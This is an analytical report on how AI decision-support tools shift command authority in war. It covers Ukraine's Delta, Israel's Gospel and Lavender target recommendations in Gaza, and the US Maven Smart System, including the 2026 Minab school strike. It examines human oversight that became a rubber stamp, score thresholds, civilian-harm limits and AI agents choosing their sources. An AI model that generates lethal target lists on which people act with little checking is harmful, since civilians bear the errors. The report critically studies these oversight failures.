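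Syrskyi's calls show that Kallberg was wrong to conclude that the age of the commander who watches everything on video was over. Watling explains that Ukrainian units had found a partial way to keep their signals from revealing a headquarters. Every element of the force has a similar satellite terminal, placed some distance from its users, so Russian direction finders detect many identical signals and can't tell a headquarters from a drone team.

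Russian drones still hunt for command posts, jammers and drone pilots, according to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, published in October 2025 by RUSI, a British defense institute. The danger is greatest within about 15 kilometers of the front, where observation is densest. Battalion commanders therefore have a strong reason to keep their staffs small and quiet, while a general far behind the lines has much less reason to stop calling.

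### Too few trained officers

Delegation requires officers who can handle the authority they are given. NV's *Intelligence officer highlights major command issues in Ukraine’s military strategy* quotes an intelligence officer with the call sign Pilgrim, who says that many brigade commanders were only senior lieutenants or company commanders in 2014 and 2015 and are "learning on the fly". A Ukrainian general could use the American manual's rule that authority should match trust in a subordinate's abilities to justify keeping some decisions rather than delegating them.

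The shortage may also explain Watling's report that detailed planning and rehearsal work better than other ways of coordinating Ukrainian attacks. Units can carry out a rehearsed plan without a large staff or a general on the phone. But they have to postpone the attack when conditions change, and they can't exploit a success beyond the planned objective, which is when a well-trained captain would be most useful. Directing captains by phone also gives them little practice at deciding for themselves, which helps to prolong the shortage.

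### Command culture and the corps reform

Ukraine inherited a Soviet system in which officers decided everything, and began moving toward mission command after 2014. At the end of 2024, The Kyiv Independent reported that soldiers still described the problems with their leadership as *radianshchyna*, "Soviet-style culture". Top-down command makes an army more dependent on its communications. *Russia's Top-Down Command Exacerbates Comms Loss, Ukraine Assault Gains* (Low, 2026) reports that when Russian troops lost access to Starlink and the messaging service Telegram in early 2026, junior officers who needed permission for any action could do very little, and Ukrainian units counterattacked. The source is a blog post, and losing communications would have hurt any army.

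Ukraine had fought mainly with brigades under improvised headquarters, an arrangement that ChinaTalk says broke down. In 2025 it was turning those headquarters into army corps. A corps commander who keeps the same brigades can learn which of their leaders to trust. But the commander can also watch the brigades' video, and the new structure doesn't stop the commander-in-chief from calling a company directly.

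Syrskyi's successor, Major General Mykhailo Drapatyi, has tried to change habits as well as structure. In September 2026 he canceled more than 30 old General Staff orders, and a corps deputy commander quoted in NV's *Drapatyi cuts unnecessary meetings, paperwork and reporting requirements* (2026) welcomed the first results. Drapatyi's published principles call for headquarters that are "smaller where possible and faster where necessary", according to NV's summary, *Drapatyi sets out leadership principles for Ukraine’s Armed Forces* (2026). *Ukraine’s new top commander is pushing to unwind a Soviet-inherited command model* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that he also wants to give experienced sergeants real authority.

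*Ukraine's military leadership shake-up* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that by the end of October, the front-line officer Yurii Butusov was saying that the army had been run from the top in "manual mode" and that Drapatyi had begun to share power. Butusov saw fewer reports going up the chain but said that gaps remained. *Drapaty Doctrine* (Cooper and Hill, 2026) goes further and describes a transition to *Auftragstaktik*, but Cooper is openly gleeful about Syrskyi's departure, and three months is a short time to change how officers behave. If company commanders now get fewer calls from the top, the main cause is probably the change of commander, since Delta still gives generals the same view.

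Germany may soon offer another comparison. In November 2026 it signed a letter of intent to become the first foreign country to use Delta, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). Germany will not receive Ukraine's combat data, but it can adapt the software to its own forces, so German officers will have to decide how much of a company's video a general may open.

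## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

The AI in Ukraine's Delta picks out vehicles and soldiers on video, and a duty officer decides what to do about them. In the Gaza war, which began with the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Israeli analysts used software that suggested buildings as possible targets and, according to officers who used it, people to kill. On the first day of the war, the Israeli military also changed its orders on who could approve a strike and how many civilians it could endanger, and these orders affected authority differently than the software did.

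### What Gospel and Lavender produce

Habsora, which means "the Gospel", suggests physical targets such as tunnels, rocket launchers and buildings. Its hundreds of predictive algorithms search intercepted calls, satellite images and social media, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. An intelligence analyst vets each result, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a store of coordinates for possible attack. In a November 2023 press release, quoted in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*, the military described the output as "a recommendation for the researcher".

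Gospel's results are meant for brigade- or division-level targeting, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, so it serves staffs well above a company commander. Its main effect was to increase the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview quoted in +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023) that analysts once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

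Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, according to officers who used it. Developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looks for similar traits in everyone else, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. Anyone who scores above a threshold becomes a possible target. A separate program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of people on the list and alerts an officer when one of them comes home.

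### The Lavender investigation

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these tools during the war. They said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's suggestions by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people.

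A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, checking that the target was a man. The militant groups' armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the software had made a mistake. The check would not reveal the error if the software had picked the wrong man because a militant had given his phone to a brother or son. B. said he contributed nothing as a human except "a stamp of approval".

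B. made dozens of these checks a day. Sixty of them take 20 minutes, so lack of time can't fully explain why they were so brief. The officers said that the procedure required nothing more and that their superiors expected them to treat Lavender's verdict almost as an order. The institution had decided in advance how much its officers should trust the machine, which differs from automation bias, where a person trusts a machine too much despite contrary evidence.

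The 90 percent figure is also less informative than it looks. Abraham describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and civil defense. A police officer outside the military wing might therefore count as a correct result. One source who had worked with the developers said they trained the software partly on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. That training would make Lavender more likely to mark other civilians with similar communication patterns.

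Some officers defended the method. B. trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another thought a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and accepted that some strikes would kill the wrong person. These defenses make the testimony more believable because the officers were not simply denouncing the software.

The Washington Post's sources support part of the account. They said analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction until the military reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation. But the newspaper also reported that vetting suggestions from Gospel and Lavender took from three minutes to five hours, so the 20-second check was not universal.

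Abraham's sources also disagree about timing. One said mass strikes on junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs, but the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. Another said the tracking programs received tens of thousands of names only weeks later. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 people were attacked, or how many of those attacks depended on Lavender.

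### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian, which had received Abraham's findings before publication, that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a longer statement published in June 2024, gives the military's version of the approval process. The IDF updated the statement in October 2026 and still describes the tools the same way.

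| Step | Officers interviewed by Abraham | The IDF's description |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Lavender scores people and marks those above a threshold | Lavender organizes existing intelligence, and Gospel suggests objects to research |
| Analyst | For junior militants, often checks only that the target is a man | Independently examines the evidence for every target |
| Intelligence officer | Adopts the list under a general approval | Must approve each target |
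| Civilian harm | A fixed number applies to all junior militants | Staff assess each strike individually |
| Decision to strike | Little reason to stop a strike within the fixed number | An operational commander weighs military, legal and humanitarian factors |

The two accounts differ most over whether Lavender processes intelligence or recommends targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate uses with different problems. The same database's scores can help analysts decide whose files to read, but they select targets if the military bombs everyone above 80 after a short check.

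The denial that the military tries to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI center at Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit. The officer, introduced as "Col. Yoav", described software that compared people with known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He also stressed that people make the final decisions. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture and the slides.

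The rest of the denial is harder to test. The IDF quotes rules that require independent checks, while the officers describe what people did, so both accounts could be accurate if wartime practice departed from the rules. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't settle the matter without full access to the systems, though it finds that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

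### The order of October 7

The best evidence of a change in formal authority comes from a New York Times investigation published on December 26, 2024. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped choose or vet targets, according to Country News. According to Israel Hayom (2024), they found that at 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, during the Hamas attack, the military issued an order giving mid-ranking officers wider power to strike. These officers could approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The Jerusalem Post adds that officers of their rank had never held such authority.

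The earlier rule was much stricter, but accounts of it vary. According to a summary in The Jerusalem Post, the air force struck in previous wars with Hamas only when it knew that no civilians would die. That can't have been true of every strike, because Israeli attacks on family homes killed 606 Palestinians in the 2014 war, according to +972 Magazine. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the military accepted the death of one civilian for a high-level militant. A former official told +972 Magazine that a strike expected to kill five civilians could be approved only if a senior Hamas commander lived in the house, and even then it was not always approved.

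The new order also allowed the military to attack militants of any rank at home among their families, including those it had usually not attacked there. One officer who worked in a target operation room said that the limit of 20 applied "even without special permission".

American practice suggests how far down this authority had moved. In a 2021 interview that Abraham cites, General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the war against the Islamic State, said he needed special permission from the four-star general who headed US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Low-level American commanders typically could not approve a strike expected to kill any civilians.

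The Israeli limit on civilian deaths per strike changed several times. B. recalled that in the first week, officers hardly counted the people in a house, and that the limit for junior militants was 15. It then fell to five and later rose again. Another of Abraham's sources said the limit was fixed at 20 in the first weeks. By the spring of 2024, the officers said, the military had stopped generating junior targets in large numbers for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. The limit could be far higher for senior Hamas commanders. One source said the army authorized the killing of about 300 civilians in an attempt to kill the brigade commander Ayman Nofal.

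In a 700-word reply to the New York Times, the military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after October 7 but said that its methods had consistently followed the law. According to the Forward, the military also pointed to Hamas's practice of embedding itself among civilians. The change of rules is therefore undisputed, unlike the way analysts used Lavender. The New York Times drew partly on data from Airwars, a London-based conflict monitor that documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Those figures show how many people the strikes killed, but not how many deaths the approving officers had expected.

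### Control through numbers

Formal authority to approve strikes moved down to mid-ranking officers, but these officers gained much less real authority. Their superiors still influenced what they approved by setting a limit on civilian deaths and demanding more targets. The score at which Lavender marked a person also influenced what they approved, though it is less clear who set that score.

The limit on civilian deaths had the most direct effect. Target files listed how many civilians a strike would probably kill, and one source told +972 Magazine that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack every target with an expected toll of five or fewer. Changing the limit allowed or ruled out strikes on many targets at once. When the limit for junior militants fell from 15 to five, B. found it very difficult to attack because whole families were often at home. The officers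 in the target room had the same software and right to approve strikes as before, but a superior had ruled out many of their targets by lowering the limit.

An officer who may risk up to 20 civilians can normally still decide that a particular foot soldier is not worth risking even one. Abraham's sources said that nobody made this judgment for junior militants, so in practice the limit served as permission. The IDF insists that officers assess every strike individually. If the sources are right, this delegation doesn't fit mission command, because subordinates were given the authority to approve strikes but were not expected to consider whether they should.

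The score threshold determined how many names reached them. "In a day without targets, we attacked at a lower threshold," B. said. Lowering it produces more names and, if the scores are at all informative, a higher share of mistakes. In an invented example, a list of 20,000 names is 90 percent correct, and a lower threshold adds 10,000 names, of which 60 percent are correct. The longer list is 80 percent correct, but it wrongly marks 6,000 people instead of 2,000. An accuracy rate measured at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a list produced at another.

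Neither B. nor Col. Yoav said who made the final decision on Lavender's score. It may have been a general, the data scientists in Unit 8200 or officers in the target room. There is therefore much stronger evidence that senior officers controlled their juniors through the limit on civilian deaths, which came from orders, than through the score.

Pressure for more targets came from above. "They really shouted at us," B. said, and an officer in the unit that produced the targets told +972 Magazine, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The pressure came from as high as the prime minister, according to an Israeli newspaper account retold in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza* (Ben Daniel, 2026). About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000.

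A count of targets is a poor measure of performance because a man misidentified as a militant adds as much to it as a real one. Ukraine's E-points have a similar weakness, but they at least reward a confirmed hit.

Junior officers sometimes also gained real authority. One of Abraham's sources noticed that the number of attacks had fallen and, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said, adding that such decisions were not made at high levels. He had considerable freedom to make more attacks possible, but no source describes a junior officer using similar freedom to remove that many people from the list.

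Software also influenced the estimate of civilian deaths. A soldier told the Washington Post that in a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts estimated occupancy by comparing the number of phones connected to a nearby cell tower with the area's usual population. If the estimate for a building was 25 percent or less, a green light appeared and the case could go to a commander. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. If it applied a district average of 25 percent to each building, a house where 40 people normally lived would count as holding 10, even if all 40 had stayed.

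Commanders couldn't easily correct such errors. Former senior officials told the Washington Post that senior commanders could not tell from intelligence reports whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One official doubted that even the report's writer always knew. A commander could therefore have final approval, as the IDF says, without knowing how much of the case rested on a machine's prediction. In terms of the earlier extension of Aghion and Tirole's model, neither the officer nor the commander knew enough to improve on the default, so whoever set the scores and limits had largely made the decision.

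The shift to AI may also have weakened juniors' influence on their superiors. According to the Washington Post, Unit 8200 had a "culture of warning" in which low-level analysts could bypass their bosses and brief top commanders. Former officers said this culture faded as the unit replaced language specialists with engineers. One experienced analyst uncovered Hamas's plan for breaking into Israel but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

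### Orders or software?

The orders alone might explain most of what happened, because a military that allows 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant will kill many civilians whether a person or a program compiles the list. The pace of the bombing gives some support to this view. The table shows target counts that +972 Magazine collected, mainly from the military, and daily averages calculated from them.

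| Period | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 war | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 war | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 war | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 war | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| First five days from October 7, 2023 | 2,687 | 5 | 537 |
| Next 30 days | about 12,300 | 30 | 410 |

The pace of strikes was highest in the first five days, before the army gave its sweeping approval to Lavender's lists. About half of the targets in those days were what the military calls "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings, which it could bomb without a score for each resident. In the 2021 war, the military already had Gospel and called its AI a success, but it struck targets at about a quarter of the later rate. This also suggests that AI alone doesn't explain the pace. But the two wars had very different aims, so the orders don't fully explain the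 difference either.

Changes during the war are better evidence because the software stayed roughly the same. When superiors lowered the limit on civilian deaths, strikes on homes became much harder to approve. Superiors also stopped mass attacks on junior militants when they wanted to save bombs or faced American pressure.

But the military needed targets to carry out the orders. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it used up its prepared list much faster, and the Washington Post's sources said that Gospel refilled the target bank so that the campaign could continue. Gospel had probably helped fill the original bank too, because the military had used it since 2021. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary, the New York Times found that the military used an unproven AI system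 on a vast scale, at a pace that made it hard to confirm that targets were legitimate.

Permission to bomb junior militants at home would also have had much less effect without a way to find them. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," B. said, because Israel had not routinely tracked them. Analysts could have identified some by hand, but not tens of thousands in a few weeks.

Ben Daniel argues that Israeli leaders intended mass killing and used AI as the means, and that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. The first claim fits the order of events. The second is convincing for attacks on thousands of named men in their homes but not for the destruction as a whole, given how much the air force bombed in the first five days. Destroying buildings does not require AI, and Netanyahu reportedly answered "Bring down buildings" when the chief of staff said that the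 army lacked 5,000 approved targets.

The orders probably did more to determine how many civilians could die in each strike, while the software did more to determine whom the military struck and how long it could keep up the pace. The IDF, by contrast, told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. A tool can make each strike more accurate and still increase total deaths if it makes many more strikes possible.

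### Inquiries since 2025

In August 2026, the Israeli military announced decisions on five of the war's best-known incidents (Owen, 2026, *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*). It opened criminal investigations into the killing of the child Hind Rajab, six relatives and two paramedics in January 2024, and the killing of 15 medical and rescue workers in March 2025. It found no basis for criminal investigations into the other three, including the attack that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024. None of the five was a strike on a suspected militant's family home, the kind of attack in which officers say they relied on Lavender.

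Owen reports that Israel had convicted only two soldiers for harming Palestinians since October 7, 2023. He works for Yesh Din, an Israeli human rights group that has long criticized the military's investigations, but the group bases its figures for earlier years on long-term monitoring. Before the war, the military referred 664 incidents in Gaza to its fact-finding body, and 41 of them led to criminal investigations.

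That body examines incidents one at a time, which suits a case like the attack on the aid convoy. It is a poor way to examine a civilian limit or a score that affected thousands of strikes. Each mid-ranking officer can answer that the expected deaths were within the limit, and the person who set the limit did not approve any particular strike. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that treats the system itself as the problem and finds that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. (The legal tests for the officers who approve strikes are a separate matter.)

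Yossi Sariel, the officer most closely associated with the software, had championed Gospel as commander of Unit 8200 and written a book arguing that AI could remove the "human bottleneck" in approving targets. He faced career consequences over his unit's failure to foresee the Hamas attack, rather than over the software. As questions about that failure grew, he announced in September 2024 that he planned to step down.

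## The Maven Smart System and the Minab school strike

Israel's Gospel and Lavender supplied officers with possible targets. The American military's Maven Smart System also suggests targets, but it shows the battlefield, proposes weapons for the targets and passes the result to someone who can approve a strike as well. American forces relied on it when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. That morning, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base, and the military's target database still listed it as a naval facility.

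### From sensor to approved strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to spare analysts from watching drone video for sixteen hours a day. Software would search the video and alert them to anything of interest. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that this was not enough because analysts still had to work across eight disconnected screens and PowerPoint slides. The Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops, brings that work into one program.

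Stanley demonstrated the software in March 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* and a CNN report carried by the television station KTVZ, a target moves through it roughly like this:

1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a common operating picture.
2. The software identifies possible targets in that data.
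3. A possible target moves into a workflow for military leaders to consider.
4. Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.
5. A commander decides whether to strike.

Maven uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarize documents. It can also help staff rank targets, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

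The fourth step matters because mission command leaves the method to the subordinate, and a course of action that names the unit, the munition and the direction of attack specifies the method. A headquarters that used to order a battalion to destroy a radar can now send the battalion a finished plan.

Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to find moving or previously unknown targets. Deliberate targets are fixed sites that staff select in advance. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of these sites, which the military has compiled over decades and military lawyers review. A fixed site on a commander's screen can therefore be the product of years of human work, some of which may be out of date.

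### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven in a series of exercises that began in 2020. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the corps's targeting staff with the staff for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq staff, reputedly the most efficient in recent American history, had more than 2,000 people. With Maven, the corps did comparable work with about 20.

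The corps also aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If the same 20 people made all of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is longer than the 20 seconds the Israeli officer B. spent on one of Lavender's suggestions, but too short to order and study a new satellite image. The figures also come from exercises, where accepting a bad target kills nobody, so they are better evidence of how fast a staff can process targets than of how well it checks them.

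The corps gained from software that lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates keep more autonomy when their superiors are overloaded, and the software removes much of that overload. Nothing in the comparison suggests that a captain or a battalion commander gained the right to approve anything.

Staff specialists lost influence too. Most of the 2,000 had probably handled only part of each target file, but someone who spends an afternoon on one site is more likely to notice a playground than someone with 72 seconds.

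### Wider access

By May 2026, Maven had more than 50,000 users. Stanley called it a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the deployed operator to the President. In 2003, Blue Force Tracking showed generals where a company was, while Maven can show many more levels of command what a unit might attack and with which weapon.

The Marine Corps has also opened Maven to Marines at every echelon. Under a license agreement dated October 1, 2026, they can get an account on any network they are authorized to use, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Previously, only certain commands had access, and only through a secret network. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in one month that summer.

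A Maven account lets a captain see more of what a general sees, but it doesn't give the captain any new authority to strike. Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application, which probably makes the reports easier for higher headquarters to search and compare.

NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations. The American command in Europe has used Maven to build a replacement for its older common operating picture. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

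People who share a program may not have access to everything in it. Sources told CNN that the Pentagon and Central Command were using classification powers to withhold even basic planning details about the Iran war from other parts of the military that had normally received them (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). One source complained that commanders only do this if they are "bizarrely paranoid" or don't trust their colleagues. Withholding these details would give people outside a small circle little chance to spot a mistake.

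### Agents that choose their sources

The Pentagon is now adding AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks and decide what to look up along the way. Its January 2026 AI strategy includes a project called Agent Network, meant to support decisions from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Stanley told Congress that European Command was also developing "agentic" tools for decision-making. He said the department had deployed more than 60,000 agents through its general AI platform, although his examples, such as searching the U.S. Code, are office work.

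An AI agent asked for target options near a port has to decide which databases to search, how old a record may be, whether to open a public map, and when to stop searching. These choices determine which options a commander sees, so the agent already makes part of the decision. Annett and Giordano's argument about "epistemic actors" applies more strongly to such an agent than to a program that always searches the same sources.

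Human analysts have always made such choices, and commanders have depended on them. An agent could be easier to supervise than an analyst because it can log every search, but only if someone reads the log. Its omissions are hard to notice in a well-written list of targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that human analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. To do that, they would need to know which sources the agent had left out.

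At Minab, an AI agent that searched only the official target database would have found a naval facility, while one that also checked a public map would have found a school. Whoever decides which sources an agent can open would gain authority over targets, and that person might be an engineer who knows nothing about Minab.

Suppliers may also want a say. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon rejected safeguards that Anthropic had proposed for its contract, and when Anthropic objected in February 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and signed with OpenAI.

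### The morning of February 28

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was one of more than 30 schools with that name serving families close to the Guard and other state institutions, but local children from Minab also attended. February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the school's staff phoned parents and asked them to pick up their children early. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. One father picked up his 10-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Two young relatives had stayed at the school to wait for their own father.

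The local governor said the strike happened at around 10:45, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, but nobody outside the military has established how many hit the school.

By March 11, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. The physical evidence also points to the United States. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school on the same day, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. President Trump first blamed Iran, and he still said "I don't think it was us" in June.

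Death tolls vary by source:

| Source | People killed |
|---|---|
| Hospital doctors that evening, reported by the Associated Press | At least 108, probably an undercount |
| Newsweek, November 2026 | 156, including 120 children |
| Airwars, reported by the Associated Press | 157 to 168, including at least 123 children |
| Iranian state media, reported by the Associated Press | 168 |
| The Washington Post, March 2026 | At least 175 |
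| Iranian state media, reported by CNN | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |

The Airwars figure is the most reliable because the group spent months confirming the names of 157 of the dead. The 157 include 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. The figure of 182 may come from someone misreading the earlier total of 168 as the number of children.

### A stale entry and a note that went unread

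The building had been part of the base until about 2017, when a new wall separated the two, according to TribLive. (The Associated Press dates the conversion to more than a decade ago.) A watchtower was removed around the same time, and the surrounding walls were painted with blue and pink murals that are visible in satellite images. Online maps labeled the building as a school, and the school had a public website.

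An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. These details come from a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A US official went further, telling the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school but that the finding did not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staffs. Either way, target developers did not know the building was a school.

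The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its data by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Reviewers looked at the Minab building several times over the years, but nobody corrected its entry.

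When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is out of date, officers are expected to check it against newer images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite pictures. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer, describes this procedure and adds that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose analysts had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. When the war made the Iranian navy a main target, the military had to rely on files that few people had maintained.

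Central Command then used the outdated data to produce the strike coordinates, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

### The pace of targeting

Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* recounts that staff reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of possible targets in the weeks before the war. Each target came with a large intelligence file to check, some of it years old.

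The joint campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After a month the total was 13,000, or about 430 a day, roughly the rate at which Israel struck Gaza in the weeks after October 7, 2023. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly used up.

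Stanley credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling this pace, and told Congress that they had cut targeting "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronize targeting had fallen "from weeks to hours". The two figures probably refer to different parts of the process, but he didn't say which part had shrunk to seconds, or whether the time was saved by spending less of it on checking.

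The daily totals don't show how long anyone spent on the Minab compound, which had probably been on a list for years. The handling of warnings about old data is more revealing. The software staff used to develop targets contained alerts that some intelligence on Iran needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

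### Who could have stopped the strike

Many people had a chance to catch the mistake, but they had very different information and powers:

| Who | What they knew or could have found out | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst, in 2019 | The site had changed | Recorded the change in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Reviewers of the database entry | Murals, a new wall, public maps and a school website | Left the entry as it was |
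| Staff who updated the no-strike lists | The same public evidence | Stopped work after the Pentagon cut their office |
| Target developers at Central Command | The age of the data, and newer images if they asked | Produced coordinates from the old data |
| Senior commanders | Alerts that intelligence on targets was badly out of date | Approved strikes anyway, according to CNN's sources |
| Reviewers in the last day or two | A comparison of old and new images, if they asked for one | Unknown |

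No-strike lists name hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the lists were out of date. His office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, was updating them until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced its size. Hegseth cut the military's civilian-harm teams by 90 percent, according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026). These teams work with commanders during target planning and help check that targets are military. Bryant is partly defending his own office, but another former Pentagon official also blamed the cuts.

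The analyst had useful knowledge but no power over the strike. The senior commanders were best placed to prevent the deaths. They apparently didn't know about the school, but they had a warning that their information might be wrong, and they could have removed the compound from the first day's list until someone had looked at a recent image.

The urgency came mostly from the plan for the opening day. A naval base can't move, unlike the truck in the captain's example, which could drive away in four minutes. Waiting would still have carried some military risk, since a surprise attack works only once and boats can leave a base. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the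 war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

The ship's crew who launched the missile could do very little to prevent the strike on the school. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that someone else has chosen, and the crew would have had no obvious reason to doubt them.

In terms of the earlier extension of Aghion and Tirole's model, the database entry worked like a default, though nobody had deliberately chosen it as one. Staff classified a building as part of a naval base when that was true, and years later the classification largely determined what happened to it because nobody with better information reached the people in charge. Real authority had moved sideways, through neglect, to whoever maintained the database. By contrast, an Israeli officer who lowered Lavender's threshold at least knew that more people would appear on the list.

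Minab also complicates Lamb's case for oversight from above, because keeping approval at a high level did not produce more careful checking. Senior commanders made the decision with the warnings available to them, and they reportedly chose speed.

### What AI did and did not do

American officials and companies have confirmed that Maven played a large part in the campaign. Claude was embedded in Maven, and a source familiar with its use told The Independent that Claude helped staff get through intelligence reports quickly but did not choose targets. Admiral Cooper said publicly that humans made the final decisions. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets", and that investigators had examined whether any AI model was to blame for the mistake.

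Other accounts give the software a bigger role. Air Force Times describes Claude as ranking targets semi-autonomously and drafting legal justifications for each strike. The Decoder reports that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure is close to the number of targets the campaign struck, so it may be a mix-up between targets suggested and targets struck. No published evidence, including these accounts, shows that Claude or Maven proposed the school as a target.

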